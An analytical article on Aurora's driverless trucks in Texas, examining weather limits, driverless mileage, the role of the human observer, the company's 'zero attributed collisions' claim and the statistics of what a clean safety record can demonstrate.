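The 40% figure is higher than the share of time it rains in Texas because a truck that cannot drive in rain needs dry weather along its whole route for the whole trip. On a ten-hour run to El Paso, a single storm in the forecast could cancel the load. The figure also includes high winds.

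If weather did take away 40% of the hours, removing every weather restriction would raise the available time from 60% to 100%, an increase of two thirds. Recovering three quarters of the lost hours would raise it to 90%, an increase of half. Aurora called the February release a "step-change" in potential uptime but did not estimate how many of the lost hours it would recover.

In July 2025, Aurora expected that validation for rain and heavy wind would let its trucks handle almost all the weather seen in the Sun Belt. It announced the February release as covering "rain", without qualification. But in May 2026 it wrote that its next software release would include validation for "more severe rain", so the February release must have covered only lighter rain. By Aurora's own account, then, that release left more to do than the company had hoped.

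Neither the February announcement nor the shareholder letter gives the rain intensity, fog density or wind speed at which a driverless truck has to stop. The 2025 safety report gave wind limits only for the launch. It also listed "light to medium" rain, which may be close to the February limit. Without numbers, customers cannot work out from public documents how often a load will be late, and other drivers do not know in what conditions they may meet a driverless truck.

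Ice remains outside the driverless operating domain, so Aurora used a safety operator for the test driving it said it did in Texas during the recent winter storm Fern. The company said on its February call that the roads were so bad that everyone stayed off them most of the time. Ice therefore probably rarely stops Aurora's trucks when human truckers could still drive. Heavy rain is a more serious limitation, because human truckers often keep driving in it.

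New software arrived in July 2026 as part of Aurora Driver 2, which also includes a new truck and second-generation hardware. Aurora had said the new hardware would clean its sensors better. Its results announcement that month did not mention rain (Aurora, 2026), so it is unclear whether the release included the promised validation for more severe rain.

Aurora's May letter does not break down driverless miles by weather, so it is also unclear how much the trucks have driven in rain since February. The distance each truck covers is indirect evidence. By October 2025, Aurora's busiest driverless truck had driven nearly 18,000 miles in one month, or a little over 4,000 a week. In May 2026, the driverless trucks hauling for Werner were averaging more than 4,000 miles a week each, close to the earlier record. Fewer stops for weather could explain the rise, but so could longer routes, and Aurora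 chose which customer's trucks to report.

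## Driverless miles, the collision record and the observer

Aurora's trucks had driven nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026, fourteen months after the launch. The company reported that total in July, when it introduced a new fleet (Aurora, 2026). Most of its earlier totals are round numbers that the trucks had recently passed, so the daily averages below are approximate. Where the source gives only the month for a total, the average is a range.

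| Date | Driverless miles so far | Driverless trucks | Miles a day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1, 2025 | 1,200 | 1 | – |
| June 30, 2025 | 20,000 | 1, then 3 in July | 310 |
| Early September 2025 | 50,000 | not published | 450 |
| Early October 2025 | 100,000 | 5 | 1,400 |
| January 2026 | 250,000 | 10 in December, then fewer | 1,300–1,700 |
| April 2026 | 370,000 | not published | 1,000–2,000 |
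| June 30, 2026 | 440,000 | not published | 800–1,150 |
| September 2026 | 500,000 | 20–25 planned | 650–1,000 |

Two of the totals are inferred. The one for early September 2025 is based on Aurora's remark that its mileage had doubled in five weeks. The latest comes from Mogg (2026), who writes in *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks* that Aurora's trucks had driven over half a million miles "in autonomous mode" since the launch. That phrase could include supervised runs, but the figure must be the driverless total because Aurora's commercial mileage, most of it supervised, grew by about two million miles between June 2025 and April 2026 alone.

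Aurora's daily driverless mileage more than quadrupled between the spring and September of 2025. Night driving allowed each truck to run for more hours, but the larger fleet probably contributed more to the increase. If all five trucks ran throughout September, they averaged about 290 miles a day each, slightly less than the single truck averaged in the spring.

From October to April the average stayed near 1,400 miles a day, even though Aurora had ten driverless trucks in December. Aurora then reduced the fleet to free capacity for validating new lanes and to prepare for new hardware. It did not publish the new fleet size, and the average fell to roughly 1,000 miles a day in the second quarter of 2026. Two trucks could have driven nearly all of that if each drove the 4,000 miles a week that Aurora reported for Werner's trucks.

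On its July 2026 call, Aurora said its fleet had about 25 trucks. The company expected to have 20 to 25 driverless trucks by the end of September, so the 25 in July probably included supervised ones. It aimed to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year.

Commercial miles, a separate and much larger count, reached 3.3 million by the end of June 2025, 3.8 million by the end of September, 4.5 million by the end of January 2026 and, according to Aurora, 5.3 million by the end of April. Driverless miles were about 7% of that last total. They made up roughly a quarter of the new commercial miles between October and January but only about 15% between February and April, so most of the new miles in both periods came from supervised runs.

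### The observer

People rode in Aurora's driverless trucks from the start. Trucking Dive described an observer in the back seat as part of the regular service, though Aurora said observers rode only on some trips. On May 16, 2025, less than three weeks after the launch, the company announced that the observer would move to the driver's seat.

Paccar, which makes Aurora's Peterbilt trucks, had asked for the change. Urmson (2025), in *Updating Our Driverless Operations*, gave the reason as "certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform", meaning parts of the truck rather than the Aurora Driver. He did not name the parts. In a photo in Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025), the Peterbilt logo was missing from the front of Aurora's first driverless truck.

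Urmson was confident that the truck did not need the observer, citing 2.7 million tests covering nearly 10,000 requirements and more than 6,000 driverless miles already completed. He wrote that the observer would not operate the vehicle and that the Aurora Driver would still handle every driving task, including pulling over if something went wrong. By this reasoning, the miles remain driverless even with somebody behind the wheel, because the system's job does not change.

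News reports described the observer's role differently. According to Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* (2025), the person would be able to intervene if needed. Dallas Innovates' *Aurora Puts ‘Observers’ Back Behind Wheel of Its Self-Driving Trucks* reported that observers would monitor the system as they had for years before the launch. Those earlier observers were trained operators whose job was to take over.

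Paccar's request makes the most sense if the observer can intervene. An observer who only watches cannot help when a prototype part fails, and could watch just as well from the back. Paccar may also have wanted a person in the seat for legal reasons or to protect its reputation, which would fit Aurora's account better.

For judging safety, the observer's job description matters less than what the observer would do in an emergency. A person who sees a crash coming and can reach the brake will probably use it. One such intervention in 440,000 miles could prevent a collision and leave the record clean, and it would happen in the kind of rare situation that ordinary driving does not test. If no observer ever touched the controls, the miles are almost as informative as miles driven with an empty seat. Aurora does not say in its shareholder letters whether any observer has touched them.

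The dispute affects about 434,000 of the 440,000 miles, which the trucks drove with a person in the driver's seat. Aurora had driven a little over 6,000 miles when it moved the observer into that seat, and it did not introduce trucks that could run without an observer until July 2026.

Remote staff are a smaller complication. In answers published by Senator Markey's office, Aurora compares them to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. The truck requests help in certain situations and follows a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. The staff cannot steer or brake, so they are unlikely to prevent a crash at highway speed. But they could help in a situation that the truck would have handled badly alone, and the mileage totals do not show how often that happens.

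### The new trucks of 2026

Aurora's solution was to buy trucks from another manufacturer. In October 2025 it announced a fleet based on the International LT, which would run without a "partner-requested observer" from the second quarter of 2026. The trucks arrived on July 22, three weeks after that quarter ended. Roush, an engineering company, fits them with Aurora's second-generation hardware and with backup systems. Aurora said it had closed its safety case for the new truck and hardware before the launch. It gave no such assurance in its announcements for El Paso and Phoenix.

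On longer routes, the new trucks may sometimes still carry a roadside assistance specialist in the back seat, according to a spokeswoman quoted in Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026). She said these employees are not observers and do not watch how the truck drives. If a tire blows out when nobody is aboard, the truck pulls over and Aurora sends someone.

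A specialist in the back can fix a tire but cannot take the wheel, so a clean record on these trucks would reflect the Aurora Driver's performance alone. One of the first customers was Detmar Logistics, which hauls sand for oil drilling over about 60 miles between Midland and Monahans in West Texas.

But only a handful of the 25 trucks operating in late July were Internationals. Paccar's chief executive, Preston Feight, said that month that the company did not yet plan to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Aurora planned to phase out the Peterbilts by the end of the year and use only International and Volvo trucks. Until then, any total that combines the two groups will mix miles with and without someone at the wheel.

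### "Zero Aurora Driver-attributed collisions"

Aurora reports "zero Aurora Driver-attributed collisions" in almost the same words each quarter. Its shareholder letters do not define "attributed" or say who makes the judgment, so presumably its own staff do. The phrase leaves out any collision that Aurora blames on somebody else, so there could have been several collisions or none.

Blame can be hard to assign. Suppose a truck brakes sharply for a plastic bag and a car rear-ends it. Police would often blame the car's driver for following too closely, even though a better truck driver would not have braked. Aurora's count might leave that crash out. Aurora's on-time figure worked in a similar way, at least in July 2025, when the company called its nearly 100% record an "Aurora-controlled rate".

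It was also unclear at first which miles the collision record covered. The July 2025 letter lists zero attributed collisions just below 3.3 million commercial miles, in the same cumulative summary. A clean record over all those miles would be far more impressive than one over 20,000 driverless miles, but for most of them an operator was on board to prevent collisions. Later letters link the claim to driverless operations.

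Crash reports to the federal regulator NHTSA provide an outside check. In 2021 the agency ordered companies to report crashes that happen while an automated system is driving or within 30 seconds afterward, whoever is at fault. The reports cover the time, place, weather, damage and injuries, although a company can ask NHTSA to keep its description of the crash confidential. They could reveal collisions that Aurora's phrase leaves out. They do not establish who was to blame, and they give no mileage, so calculating a crash rate still requires Aurora's own mileage figures.

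The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, argues that "mostly voluntary" federal reporting leaves the public uninformed about the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to Land Line. The association's members compete with driverless trucks, and its criticism overlooks the crash reports that NHTSA requires. But the criticism is fair for nearly all other safety data, because Aurora chooses whether to publish its mileage, its observers' interventions and its near misses.

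A July 2026 collision in Fort Worth shows how much the definition matters. One of Aurora's trucks entered an intersection on a light that had been green for more than 25 seconds, and a vehicle that had run a red light collided with it. Both vehicles were significantly damaged, but nobody reported a serious injury. An experienced operator was driving the truck manually on a development trip, so the collision does not count against the Aurora Driver, and NHTSA's order probably did not require a report.

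Urmson described the crash to analysts as evidence for the system. The Aurora Driver's software was running but not controlling the truck, and the logs showed that it had perceived the other vehicle nearly six seconds before impact. In simulation, it slowed and avoided the collision. Six seconds is plenty of time to slow a truck on a frontage road, so the result is believable, though Aurora ran the simulation itself and chose which crash to present.

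The example also undermines Aurora's way of counting. The operator had the right of way, and most people would not blame them for the crash. Urmson argued that the Aurora Driver would have avoided it anyway. If a good driver avoids crashes that would have been somebody else's fault, Aurora should report all its collisions, including those it attributes to others.

### What a clean record proves

If the trucks cause collisions at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance that they drive *n* miles without causing one is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. A clean record over *n* miles therefore rules out rates above 3/*n* with 95% confidence. At 250,000 miles that limit was 12 collisions per million miles, and at 440,000 it was 6.8. The true rate could be far lower, but the trucks have not driven enough miles to show it.

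Human truck drivers crash much less often than that. Federal data from the early 2020s show about half a million police-reported crashes involving large trucks each year, of which roughly 115,000 caused injuries but no deaths. Large trucks drive about 330 billion miles a year. The last row of the table uses the 5,340 deaths that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported for 2024.

| Outcome | Large trucks, per million miles | Expected in 440,000 miles | Miles without one needed to show a lower rate |
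|---|---|---|---|
| Any police-reported crash | 1.5 | 0.7 | 2 million |
| Crash with injuries but no deaths | 0.35 | 0.15 | 9 million |
| Death | 0.016 | 0.007 | 185 million |

Ordinary trucks driving 440,000 miles would have about an even chance of having no police-reported crashes of any kind. Aurora counts only the crashes it attributes to its system. If truck drivers cause half of the crashes they are in, ordinary trucks would have about a 70% chance of matching Aurora's record. The comparison still favors Aurora, because the national rates include city streets and country roads, while Aurora's trucks drive mostly on interstates, which are safer per mile. The operator in the Fort Worth crash had driven heavy trucks for more than two million miles, over four times the whole driverless fleet's total, with what Urmson called a spotless record.

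The mileage is enough to rule out a very bad system. If the Aurora Driver had been causing collisions ten times as often as the average truck is involved in a police-reported crash, it would almost certainly have caused several by June 2026, unless observers had prevented them.

A larger fleet of 200 trucks, each driving 4,000 miles a week, would cover two million miles in two and a half weeks and nine million in under three months. Comparing deaths would require 185 million miles, which would take the fleet more than four years, and a single death during that time would raise the requirement to about 290 million. Even a system much safer than human drivers would probably have some crashes over such distances, and Aurora would then have to compare crash rates instead of relying on a clean record.

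Pooling the miles also hides differences between them. Aurora does not break down the driverless total by night, lane or rain in its shareholder letters from July 2025 to May 2026 or in its July 2026 announcement. Its launch dates imply that the first 20,000 miles were all by day and in clear weather, and that the first 100,000 were all between Dallas and Houston. Aurora added rain to the driverless service with the February 2026 release. The trucks passed 250,000 miles in January and drove at most 190,000 more by the end of June. If a tenth of those later miles were in rain, a clean record in rain would rule out only rates above about 160 collisions per million miles.

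Aurora also released new software several times during the 440,000 miles, all of which predate the launch of its second-generation trucks. Much of that record is still relevant because the new system builds on the same technology, but faults in the new computer, sensors or truck would not appear in it.

### Aurora's reply

When Urmson defended Aurora's trucks in May 2025, he relied mainly on the tests and analysis in the safety case and mentioned the 6,000 miles as further support. He was right to put the safety case first, because no company could drive 185 million miles without an operator before deciding whether it was safe to do so, and simulation can cover emergencies too rare to meet on the road.

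But the number of tests, like the number of miles, does not show how hard the situations were. Aurora has published neither the 10,000 requirements nor the results, so outsiders cannot judge the most important part of the argument. On the July 2026 call, Urmson told analysts that Aurora had "earned third-party validation" for its safety case, but in his prepared remarks he did not name the third party or explain what it had examined.
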